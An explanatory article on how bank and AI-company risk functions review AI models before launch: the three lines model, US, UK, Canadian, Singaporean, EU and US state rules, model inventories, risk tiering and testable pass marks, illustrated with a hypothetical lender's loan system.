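# How a second-line risk and compliance function challenges AI models before deployment

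## What is a second line, and why do firms have one?

A second line is the group of risk and compliance staff who set standards for the teams that build and sell a firm's products, check those teams' work and challenge it. Many large firms have one, especially banks. The name comes from the three lines model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk inside a firm. The first line is the teams that build, sell or run a product and own its risks. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. When the product is an AI model, the second line's job includes reviewing it before launch.

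Suppose a lender's product team wants to launch an AI system on Friday. The system reads loan applications from small businesses and predicts which borrowers will repay. The team has tested it on two years of the lender's past loans. On Tuesday, a reviewer from the risk function reads the results and thinks the testing is insufficient, because the lender plans to use the system in a region where it has never lent and no test covers applicants there.

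The product team may build the system, test it and argue for launching it, but it remains responsible for the risk after the reviewer signs off. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body whose papers gave the three lines model its usual form. Its 2020 paper, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, keeps responsibility for managing risk with first-line staff even where the law requires the risk function to report to the board.

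The reviewer may monitor, advise, test, analyse and report, but the IIA's list of second-line activities does not include stopping a launch. The IIA leaves the assignment of roles to the lender's board and executives, so the reviewer can delay the system past Friday only if they have granted that power. An internal auditor may assess the quality of the lender's reviews but may not approve the system or take charge of fixing it, because auditors cannot independently audit management decisions they made themselves.

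The lines are numbered, but the IIA notes that all three roles operate at the same time. So the reviewer could have raised the missing region months earlier, when it would have been easier to fix.

In principle, firms could leave all this to the product team. "In a perfect world, perhaps only one line of defense would be needed," the IIA wrote in 2013, as quoted in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* by the risk commentator Norman Marks. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes what goes wrong when business staff question the models they use. They tend to accept results that favour them and concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay. They may also take good results so far as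 proof that the risk is low. At the lender, sales managers would complain quickly about a system that rejected too many applicants but would have much less reason to complain about one that approved too many.

A separate function can also look for weaknesses that models share. Several models may rely on the same data or assumption and fail together, and a team that works on only one of them would struggle to notice that dependence.

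### How the model spread

Nobody has established where the three lines model came from. Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories of military, sporting and quality-control origins, and says the model was developed in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors, suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. According to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary from the risk-software company Protecht, the British regulator observed that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach.

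The financial crisis of 2007-2008 made the three lines model far more popular. Failures of risk management had helped cause the crisis, and regulators began to pay more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees. They also began to recommend the model by name. In 2010 two European federations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, published a diagram of it in guidance on an EU company law directive. The IIA adapted the diagram for a January 2013 position paper, *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*, and its version became the dominant one. Marks recalls IIA leaders telling him that the paper was meant to explain internal audit's relations with management and other overseers, not to give firms a governance framework to adopt.

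In 2020 the IIA dropped "Defense" from the model's name, reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defense. It also put the first and second lines together under management, where the 2013 diagram had shown senior management apart from both. On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced its position paper with the current version, a Statement of Position addressed mainly to boards. Doug Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure intact, and Protecht sees no material difference from 2020. Marks objects that the definition of the second line is now so broad, and has so few examples, that information security and finance could both claim to belong. All three versions define the second line in a way that includes a team that reviews AI models.

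Two surveys that Schuett cites suggest that most firms with internal auditors now use the model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed the IIA's version. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% reported having implemented it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions.

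Both surveys asked auditors, whose professional body publishes the three lines model, and auditors at firms with very different arrangements could all have answered yes. Mabwe, Ring and Webb found no common understanding of the model among the firms they studied for *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the three lines, though the big companies did have internal audit. Several AI developers have since published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which AI capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides.

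### Model risk, validation and effective challenge

Model risk is the chance of harm or loss from a model that is wrong or used wrongly, a distinction the Federal Reserve and OCC drew in 2011. Errors can enter a model at any point, from the choice of data to the software that runs it. A sound model can also do damage when someone uses it outside the setting its developers intended. The lender's problem is of this second kind, since its model's predictions may be accurate for the old region but worthless in the new one.

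The successor to that text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, is not binding on banks and excludes generative AI and agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or moving data). It also defines model risk more narrowly, as adverse *financial* consequences rather than the adverse consequences in general of the 2011 definition. A system that wrongly rejects sound businesses harms people whose losses may never appear in the lender's accounts. Neither text lists that harm, but the 2011 definition could include it.

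A bank may have too many models for reviewers to study them all equally closely, so reviewers sort them by risk and examine the riskier ones in more depth. This is called tiering. Reviewers start with materiality, meaning how much depends on a model. The Federal Reserve derives materiality from the model's purpose and its exposure, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. The overall risk also depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The lender's loan system would be in a high tier, and a tool that routes its internal mail would be in a low one.

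Validation is the testing and analysis reviewers use to judge whether a model works as claimed and where it fails. Developers test their models too, and validation includes checking whether their evidence is good enough. Validation normally comes before first use. The 2026 guidance allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use.

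The reviewer can do more than approve or reject the system. The reviewer records the missing tests as a finding, which is a defect that the first line must fix or that someone must formally accept. The reviewer could also give conditional approval, which is permission to launch within stated limits or with fixes due by a date. For example, the system could go live on Friday in the old region only, and the team would test it on applicants from the new region before extending it there. If a senior executive launches it everywhere against the reviewer's advice, that is an override. The risk that remains after the safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and there will always be some because validation does not make a model perfect.

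A firm can receive a good validation report and still change nothing. The 2011 guidance therefore rests on a more demanding idea, effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The regulators set three conditions for effective challenge, and the 2026 text has a counterpart for each.

| 2011 condition | What the Federal Reserve and OCC meant by it | 2026 counterpart |
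|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Reviewers have stronger reasons to object when they work apart from the developers and when pay and culture support them | Independence sufficient to stay objective |
| Competence | Technical knowledge and modelling skill | Expertise to make a critical and objective challenge |
| Influence | Explicit authority, stature in the firm, and support from higher management | Organisational standing and influence to bring about change |

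The second and third rows differ little, but in the first, on incentives, the 2026 text no longer includes pay and culture in its account of effective challenge. Incentives are what reviewers stand to gain or lose by objecting. A reviewer can sit in a separate department and still receive a bonus that depends on launches. The 2026 text does mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators, as a conflict of interest for the bank to manage. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

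Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. At the lender, a reviewer with too little modelling skill would not have noticed the missing region. One who noticed but hoped for a job on the product team next year might have let it pass. A skilled and willing reviewer would still have lacked influence if the reply to their memo came on Monday, after the launch.

### Helping and challenging at once

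The IIA gives the second line the job of providing "expertise, support, monitoring and challenge", and support and challenge are in tension. Reviewers support the product team by working closely with it to explain the standard, suggest tests and help design fixes, but they must also be ready to tell the same people that their work is not good enough. *The three lines of defence*, a Risk.net commentary, places second-line managers roughly halfway between the first and third lines and describes a danger on each side. Managers who drift towards the first line, the source of the firm's profits and power, become pushovers, while those who keep too far away grow wary of helping the business solve its problems.

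AI models seem to pull reviewers further towards the developers. Model managers at banks want to be involved during development and expect the first line to lead the testing of AI models, according to a conference report that Risk.net lists under *Three lines of defence*. If the reviewer had joined the lender's project early, in the spring, the team could have looked for data on the new region before anyone promised a launch date. But the reviewer would then have helped to write the test plan, and on Tuesday would be judging partly his or her own work.

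Internal auditors have a rule against giving assurance on activities they are responsible for, or recently were. The IIA's 2020 paper sets no such rule for the second line, and it allows firms to blend first- and second-line roles, even in one person.

The second line is also part of management. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and some regulators require it, but the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". Reviewers take part in management's decisions, so they see the lender's system on Tuesday, while someone can still change it. They also share an employer, and at some level a boss, with the people who want to deploy it on Friday.

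### Auditors, red teams and outside evaluators

Other groups also examine AI systems, and a firm can mistake their work for a second-line review. Internal audit is the easiest to tell apart. The Federal Reserve expects auditors to evaluate whether a bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and generally not to repeat the validation. An auditor at the lender might check the files on twenty launches to see how many had open findings, who accepted them and whether the fixes were made on time. That work could expose a weak review function, but it would not determine whether this system is ready to deploy.

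A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail or misbehave. If it sits inside the product group, its members may know the system better than any reviewer and find faults that a validation would miss, but they answer to the person who wants to launch. Mabwe and colleagues describe UK financial firms with several layers of defence inside the first line, labelled 1a and 1b, and a product group's red team fits 1b. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, advises care with such splits because they can dilute or fragment responsibility. The 2011 incentives condition is the better guide to whether the team does second-line work, although one could argue from the IIA's definition of the lines as roles, not departments, that red-teamers do such work wherever they sit. A reviewer should use the red team's results,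 and ask who chose its targets and what it had no time to try.

An outside evaluator works for another organisation. The IIA's nearest category is the external assurance provider, which a firm brings in to satisfy regulators or to add to its internal checks. Outside evaluators do not depend on the firm for promotion, but they may depend on it for their next contract. They can examine only what the firm lets them see, and they usually have no authority inside it. If the lender hired one this week, someone on its staff would still have to read the report and decide what it meant for Friday. The Federal Reserve therefore advises banks that use outside help to oversee that work and build it into their own model risk management.

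## Which rules call for independent review of AI models?

Bank regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada expect someone other than the developers to review a bank's important models, although the US guidance does not cover generative AI or agents. Rules for AI companies are newer and deal mostly with publishing how a company manages risk. Among these, only the European Union's voluntary code describes a role much like a second line. None of the rules for banks or AI companies gives a reviewer a legal right to stop a launch, so the small-business lender's board would still need to give its reviewer that power.

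The rules also differ in legal force. A statute carries penalties. Supervisory guidance describes what regulators regard as sound practice, and examiners, the officials who inspect banks, can criticize a bank that falls short of it. That criticism can lead management to act long before any court case. A code of practice commits only the companies that sign it.

### US banks: SR 11-7 and its replacement

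On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. US banks followed this guidance until April 17, 2026, when the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as a risk-based approach tailored to each bank.

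In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers could do some of the validation work, but an independent party had to review it critically and add its own checks. Validators were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher up. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank should forbid use of the model or allow it only "under very tight constraints" until the deficiencies were fixed, and it should reject the model if they were too severe to fix.

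If the lender had been a US bank in 2025, the reviewer could have opened Tuesday's memo with that passage. SR 26-2 keeps expert and independent challenge as a principle but contains none of these instructions. The Federal Reserve's only guidance now on what should follow a bad result is that validation clarifies whether "corrective actions may be warranted".

SR 26-2 also loosens the exception for launching a model before validation. SR 11-7 allowed this when validation was not feasible, for example because too little data existed. The example in SR 26-2 is "an urgent business need", which a product team with a promised launch date can usually claim. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a memo from a consultancy that sells model-risk services to banks, advises that such launches be infrequent and have a deadline for fixing outstanding issues. The advice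 is sensible, but SR 26-2 includes neither condition.

SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 are more similar on independence than they appear. SR 26-2 plays down organisational structure, but SR 11-7 had held long before that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and treated separate reporting lines as one possible way to support it.

Far fewer banks now fall within the guidance. The FDIC generally excused its banks with under $1 billion in assets from SR 11-7, whereas the agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion. A smaller bank with many complex models may still fall within it. Some evidence suggests that small banks thought the old guidance required more than it did. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, notes that in 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their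 models every year.

The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. So an examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation has to show that skipping it was unsafe, which is easier after a loss.

### The gap for generative AI and agents

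SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or code) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to govern these systems through their own risk management and does not specify who should review them, or when.

Whether the guidance covers the lender's loan system therefore depends on how the team built it. A statistical model trained on past loans is in scope. A large language model that reads the application and returns a probability of repayment is out of scope, though it makes the same prediction. CRA points out that agents often contain traditional models, so a single product can be partly in scope and partly out.

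Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-moving technology may need a different approach. The wording of SR 11-7 partly supports her, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which a chatbot that drafts letters does not do. But under one of its footnotes, approaches outside that definition should still go through a rigorous control process. Bowman expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to provide that control for generative AI and agents, but did not name them.

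CRA accepts part of this argument. It argues that because the technology is so new, telling banks that the same principles apply would give them little practical help, and that regulators would do better to gather evidence first. It also warns that the exclusion is "not a free pass", and reports that model risk staff welcomed the new focus on materiality but worried about the lack of guidance on generative AI.

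The agencies have been slow to gather that evidence. In April the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. CRA still described it as planned in July, and there was no public sign of it by early December 2026, so its questions remain unknown. The agencies are consulting separately on how banks manage the risks of outside suppliers, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave respondents more time in November.

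Acting alone, the OCC announced a framework on November 4 for examiners who assess banks' use of AI (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). (A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" for what federal law had called artificial intelligence.) The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). Its sixteen components include testing, model risk management and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". Uses with more serious consequences may warrant stronger controls, including "more independent validation".

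The OCC's framework ranks systems more by what could go wrong than by how sophisticated they are. Under this framework, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This approach is in tension with SR 26-2, which sorts systems by technology first and excludes deterministic rule-based software.

However, a reviewer should not rely too heavily on the framework, because it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. Banks may adapt how independent their reviews are to how the AI is used. The lender's reviewer could treat the framework as a list of questions an examiner might ask, and ask the product team to answer them first.

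*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. State regulators have gone further in public. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. These materials could matter most for banks below the $30 billion mark.

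Critics want firmer federal rules. In American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI by themselves, and *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that they must still address its risks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of attorneys general had asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes a call by the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat for regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. Her complaint may matter more to a second line, because better guidance would help reviewers little if examiners could not press a bank to follow it.

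### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU

SR 11-7 became a template for regulators abroad, and several of them have kept closer to it than the US agencies. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. CRA credits it with making model risk a discipline in its own right. One of its five principles is independent validation. SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, and the PRA expects each to make a named senior manager accountable for its whole model risk framework. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative output, which makes it much easier to include text-generating systems.

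Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers insurers as well as banks. OSFI's definition of a model is the broadest of the group. By CRA's reading, E-23 treats essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model, including black-box AI. On that reading, a Canadian lender's loan system would be covered whether or not it was generative.

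The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has written separate guidance for AI, starting with a 2024 information paper on what banks were already doing. In November 2025 it proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management for all financial institutions, which expressly cover generative AI and agents, and took comments until the end of January 2026. Firms would have twelve months to adapt once MAS issues the final text. CRA's July 2026 survey of foreign rules still cited the 2024 paper and mentioned no final guidelines.

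EU law is stronger but narrower in scope. CRA describes binding rules on the models banks use to calculate their capital, along with a European Central Bank guide with a section on machine learning. The EU's AI Act separately classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, document the systems, provide for human oversight and assess whether the systems conform to the law. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to apply these duties from December 2, 2027.

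For credit systems, however, the developer carries out that conformity assessment itself, so the AI Act does not require independent review, although it carries heavier penalties than any banking guidance. Its credit provisions also cover only loans to individuals, so they would not apply to much of the lender's business, which is lending to companies.

### The EU code for AI developers

The nearest thing to a second-line rule for AI companies is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These models can pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build biological weapons. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

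One of the chapter's commitments is to allocate responsibility within the company for systemic risk. It names four responsibilities, which correspond closely to the three lines and the board.

| Responsibility in the Code | Who would hold it | Counterpart in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risk oversight" | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board |
| "Systemic risk ownership" | Executives who run research or product development | First line |
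| "Systemic risk support and monitoring" | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| "Systemic risk assurance" | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Third line |

Under the Code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. This is a firmer rule about structure than anything in SR 26-2, but it is not quite compulsory, even for signatories. The Code presumes that a company which makes these appointments has met the commitment, but it also allows a company to divide the work differently to suit its size and structure.

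The Code does not include challenge in the second-line role, although the IIA counts it as part of the job. The Code does list conducting risk assessments as a task for the executive in that role. A team that writes an assessment is poorly placed to challenge it, so at some companies the auditors or the board could be the first to review it critically, and they may do so late.

Other parts of the chapter make up for some of this. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must assess the model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. A company that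 has not signed the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, takes a lighter approach. Its fullest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that covers how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, how they use outside assessors, and what internal governance ensures that these processes are carried out.

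SB 53 does not specify what that governance should be. A company could comply by describing a review committee chaired by its head of product. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep a published promise of independent review, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to word the promise vaguely.

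The law is more useful to individual reviewers. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees are largely the people who would do second-line work at an AI company. The protection makes it less risky for them to object to a launch, although it does not help them delay one.

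New York's RAISE Act also lets companies design their own internal governance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, a new office in the state's financial regulator, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

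A stricter California bill from 2024, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits by independent third parties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. SB 53 was the compromise that followed. In Washington, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would temporarily suspend state laws on model development and, as CRA summarises it, require independent verification for large frontier developers. Neither state now requires such an outside check.

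### Where the rules diverge

| Rule and status | Independence of the reviewer | Review before use | Generative AI and agents | If a firm falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks: SR 26-2, since April 2026 | Enough to stay objective | Generally, with exceptions | Excluded | No criticism for non-compliance alone |
| UK banks: SS1/23, since May 2024 | Separate from development | Expected, with controlled exceptions | Within a broad definition | Supervisory action, with a senior manager accountable |
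| Canada: E-23, from May 2027 | Separate from development, scaled to risk | Expected, scaled to risk | Covered | Supervisory action |
| Singapore: guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Greater for riskier uses | Expected, scaled to risk | Covered | Supervisory action |
| EU Code: voluntary, published July 2025 | Executive outside research and product, plus outside evaluators | Yes | Covered | Fines under the AI Act |
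| California: SB 53, since January 2026 | Company decides | Company describes its process | Covered | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company decides | Company describes its process | Covered | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |

Regulators disagree most over whether new technology needs new rules. The US agencies hold that generative AI and agents differ enough from older models to need separate treatment. Britain and Canada apply their existing principles to AI and leave firms to work out the tests. Some testing methods, such as comparing a model's forecasts with later outcomes, do not transfer easily to a system that writes emails, which supports the US position. But the case for having someone other than the developer look at the results does not depend on the technology, so the agencies could have kept that requirement while they worked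 on the rest of the rules.

There is also a trade-off between precise duties and enforceable ones. SR 11-7 gave the most detailed account of what a reviewer should be able to do, but it was only guidance, and the agencies have now withdrawn it. The laws with the largest penalties leave most of the detail to the company. The EU Code comes closest to combining precision with enforceability, but a developer can decline to sign it.

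International banks must deal with all of these rules at once. If a bank launched a language-model loan system in New York, London and Toronto next summer, model guidance would cover the system in London and Toronto but not in New York. CRA recommends keeping a single inventory and a single framework, and treating the most demanding rule as binding wherever obligations overlap. This would help a reviewer in New York, because the bank could not easily ignore a finding at home that its London office must resolve.

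## What standards does a second line set for AI systems?

A second line writes down the requirements a model must meet before anyone uses it, and what has to happen if the model falls short. Written standards settle some arguments in advance. For example, if a lender already requires every model to have test data from each region where it will operate, the product team has to produce the data or ask for an exception. Without that rule, a reviewer could object only from personal judgement, and the team could reply with its own.

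Bank regulators have published detailed outlines for such standards. The outlines differ in legal force and leave each firm to set nearly all the numbers.

### The definition and the inventory

In *Guideline E-23*, OSFI expects institutions to survey their business periodically for new models, including those from suppliers, so that reviewers don't miss systems nobody has reported. AI makes this harder because a department can start using a language model by switching on a feature in software it already has.

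The second line must also decide what counts as a model. A narrow definition keeps the list of models short but lets teams avoid review by calling their system something else. When Canadian firms asked for a narrower definition, OSFI replied that it had left the wording "intentionally broad" and that the work should depend on the risk. A firm may exempt models with negligible risk from most requirements, but it must approve and track those exemptions. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), banks should also consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based systems that fall outside the definition but materially affect business decisions. OSFI's approach seems safer because the second line at least sees the models it exempts.

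Each model then gets an entry in an inventory. OSFI requires six facts about every model, such as its owner, its origin and its risk rating. For models with more than negligible risk, it requires eleven more, including the version, the data sources, the approved uses and the date of the next review. The PRA also expects banks to compare a model's intended use with its actual use, and to record its operating boundaries, which are roughly the range of data the developers used to build it. Banks should assume that using a model beyond those boundaries increases the risk.

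An entry for the lender's loan system might have looked like this in the spring:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of small-business lending |
| Purpose | Predict which applicants will repay |
| Origin | Built in-house on a supplier's language model |
| Data | Two years of the lender's past loans |
| Operating boundary | Regions where the lender already lends |
| Intended use | All regions, including one new one |
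| Approved uses | None yet |
| Depends on | The supplier's language model, also used in two other systems |

The operating boundary does not match the intended use. Anyone who read the entry in the spring could have seen the problem the reviewer found on Tuesday. The last row would help the lender with a different problem, which is knowing which systems to retest if the supplier changes its language model.

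Teams have little reason to do the tedious work of keeping an inventory accurate unless something depends on it. PwC's *Model Risk Management of AI and Machine Learning Systems*, an older overview of bank practice, describes inventory software that also handles approvals. If the lender uses such software, a team has to fill in the inventory entry before it can get approval.

### Tiering three systems

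Once a model is in the inventory, reviewers assign it to a tier. The Federal Reserve, the PRA and OSFI all combine materiality with inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. None of them prescribes a formula or a number of tiers, but OSFI expects clear, measurable criteria, so that two people rating the same model should reach similar answers.

Singapore's regulator, MAS, has proposed factors specifically for AI. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a compliance firm's summary of the proposal, lists them as impact, complexity and reliance. Impact covers the effect on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity includes how opaque the model is and any problems with its data. Reliance is how far important decisions depend on the system. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a firm would assess each use of AI separately,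 so one language model could receive several ratings.

MAS issued its final guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The oversight requirements take effect in October 2027, and the controls on each stage of a system's life follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

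Suppose the lender uses one supplier's language model in three systems. A search tool finds and summarises internal policies for staff. A complaints assistant drafts replies that staff read and send to customers. The loan system predicts which applicants will repay, and the lender uses its predictions to accept or reject them. The second line scores each system from 1 to 3 on each MAS factor and adds up the scores. A total of 8 or 9 puts a system in the high tier, 6 or 7 in the medium tier, and anything less in the low tier.

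| System | Impact | Reliance | Complexity | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff search tool | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Low |
| Complaints assistant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Medium |
| Credit decision model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | High |

The three systems are in different tiers because people use their output differently. The language model is equally opaque in all three, so complexity does not distinguish them. A wrong answer from the search tool may waste an employee's afternoon, while one from the loan system may deny a sound business the money it needs to stay open.

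A change of use can therefore move a system to another tier even if the software stays the same. If the assistant began sending its own replies, its reliance score would rise to 3 and its total to 8, which would put it in the high tier. If complaints staff started pasting the search tool's summaries into letters to customers, the tool would be used for the same purpose as the assistant but would have had only a low-tier review.

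Adding up scores can understate the risk of a simple system. A simple statistical formula that decided every loan would score 3 for impact, 3 for reliance and only 1 for complexity. Its total of 7 would put it in the medium tier, although a mistake in it could affect every borrower. The lender could fix this with a rule that any system deciding who gets credit goes in the high tier, whatever its total.

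Human checks also complicate the scoring. The assistant scores 2 for reliance partly because staff read each draft, but that reading could count as a safeguard, which an inherent risk rating should ignore. OSFI's criteria do not fully settle the point, since they cover inherent risk but include a model's level of autonomy. A sensible rule is to let a human check lower the score only if staff cannot skip it. Otherwise the lender might give the assistant a lighter review because of a check that staff stop doing when they are busy.

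Teams would usually prefer a lower tier because it means less work. The PRA makes a model's owner accountable for putting it in the correct tier, but expects validators to reassess the choice independently. It also expects banks to consider unrepresentative data when they set the tier, which would be a reason to put the loan system in a higher tier even if the lender had rated it medium.

### The evidence each tier needs

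OSFI expects the risk rating to determine how much documentation a team supplies, how deep the review goes, how senior the approver must be and how closely the firm monitors the model afterwards. The lender might turn that into the following requirements.

| Tier and system | Evidence from the team | Approver | Next scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: staff search tool | A statement of purpose and a sample of answers checked against the source documents | Head of the department using it | Two years |
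| Medium: complaints assistant | Tests on past complaints, with results for each type of complaint and group of customers | Head of model risk | One year |
| High: credit decision model | Tests in every region of use and under worse economic conditions, a comparison with a simpler model, and full documentation | Model risk committee | Six months |

The requirements for the credit model follow the PRA's outline. Developers should test a model on real outcomes from varied, relevant conditions and on plausible scenarios that have not happened yet. Where feasible, they should also compare it with a challenger model, an alternative built for the same task. The documentation should be detailed enough for an outside expert to understand the model and reproduce its results.

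Reviewers who only list the evidence they require can still receive a lot of documentation that proves little. They also need to say what result would be good enough.

### What makes a standard testable

"The system must be safe" is a poor standard because no test result could show that a system had broken it. The product team and the reviewer could agree that the complaints assistant is polite and generally accurate but sometimes gives customers the wrong deadline for an appeal, and still disagree about whether it is safe.

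A testable standard might require the lender to show, with 95% confidence and on a random sample of last year's complaints, that fewer than 1 in 100 replies to small-business complaints give a wrong deadline, amount or right of appeal. This defines failure closely enough that two people reading the same reply should usually agree on whether it failed. It also specifies the failure rate allowed, the population and the confidence required.

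The confidence level limits the chance that an assistant with too high an error rate passes by luck, which can happen on a small sample. At 95% confidence, an assistant whose true error rate is at or above the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time. Stricter limits and higher confidence require more tests.

The choice of population can hide a serious problem. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 complaints a year, of which 9,500 are routine and 500 come from businesses close to insolvency. The assistant makes errors in 0.2% of the routine replies and 8% of the others. That makes 59 errors, or 0.59% of the total, which meets a limit of 1%. Yet the assistant gives wrong information to about one in twelve of the customers whom an error would hurt most. A separate limit for those customers would expose the problem.

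A single pass mark can also encourage the wrong behaviour. The assistant could meet its error limit by refusing to answer anything difficult, and the loan system could avoid bad loans by rejecting almost every applicant. The lender therefore needs a second pass mark for each system, based on the share of complaints the assistant resolves and the share of sound businesses the loan system accepts.

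The lender bases its pass marks on how often a system fails at a particular job, whereas many thresholds in AI companies' frontier safety frameworks concern a model's capabilities.

### Who chooses the pass marks

The Federal Reserve refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds" without suggesting any. The PRA expects the board to set thresholds for acceptable performance and tolerance for errors as part of deciding how much model risk the bank will accept. Developers supply the criteria and tests for a particular model, and validators examine whether that evidence is good enough.

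This division makes sense because developers know most about how a model might fail but also have the most to gain from an easy test. The board is unlikely to know whether 1% is a reasonable error rate for letters about appeals. It can decide that the bank will tolerate very few errors that make customers lose their legal rights, and leave the second line to set the maximum error rate.

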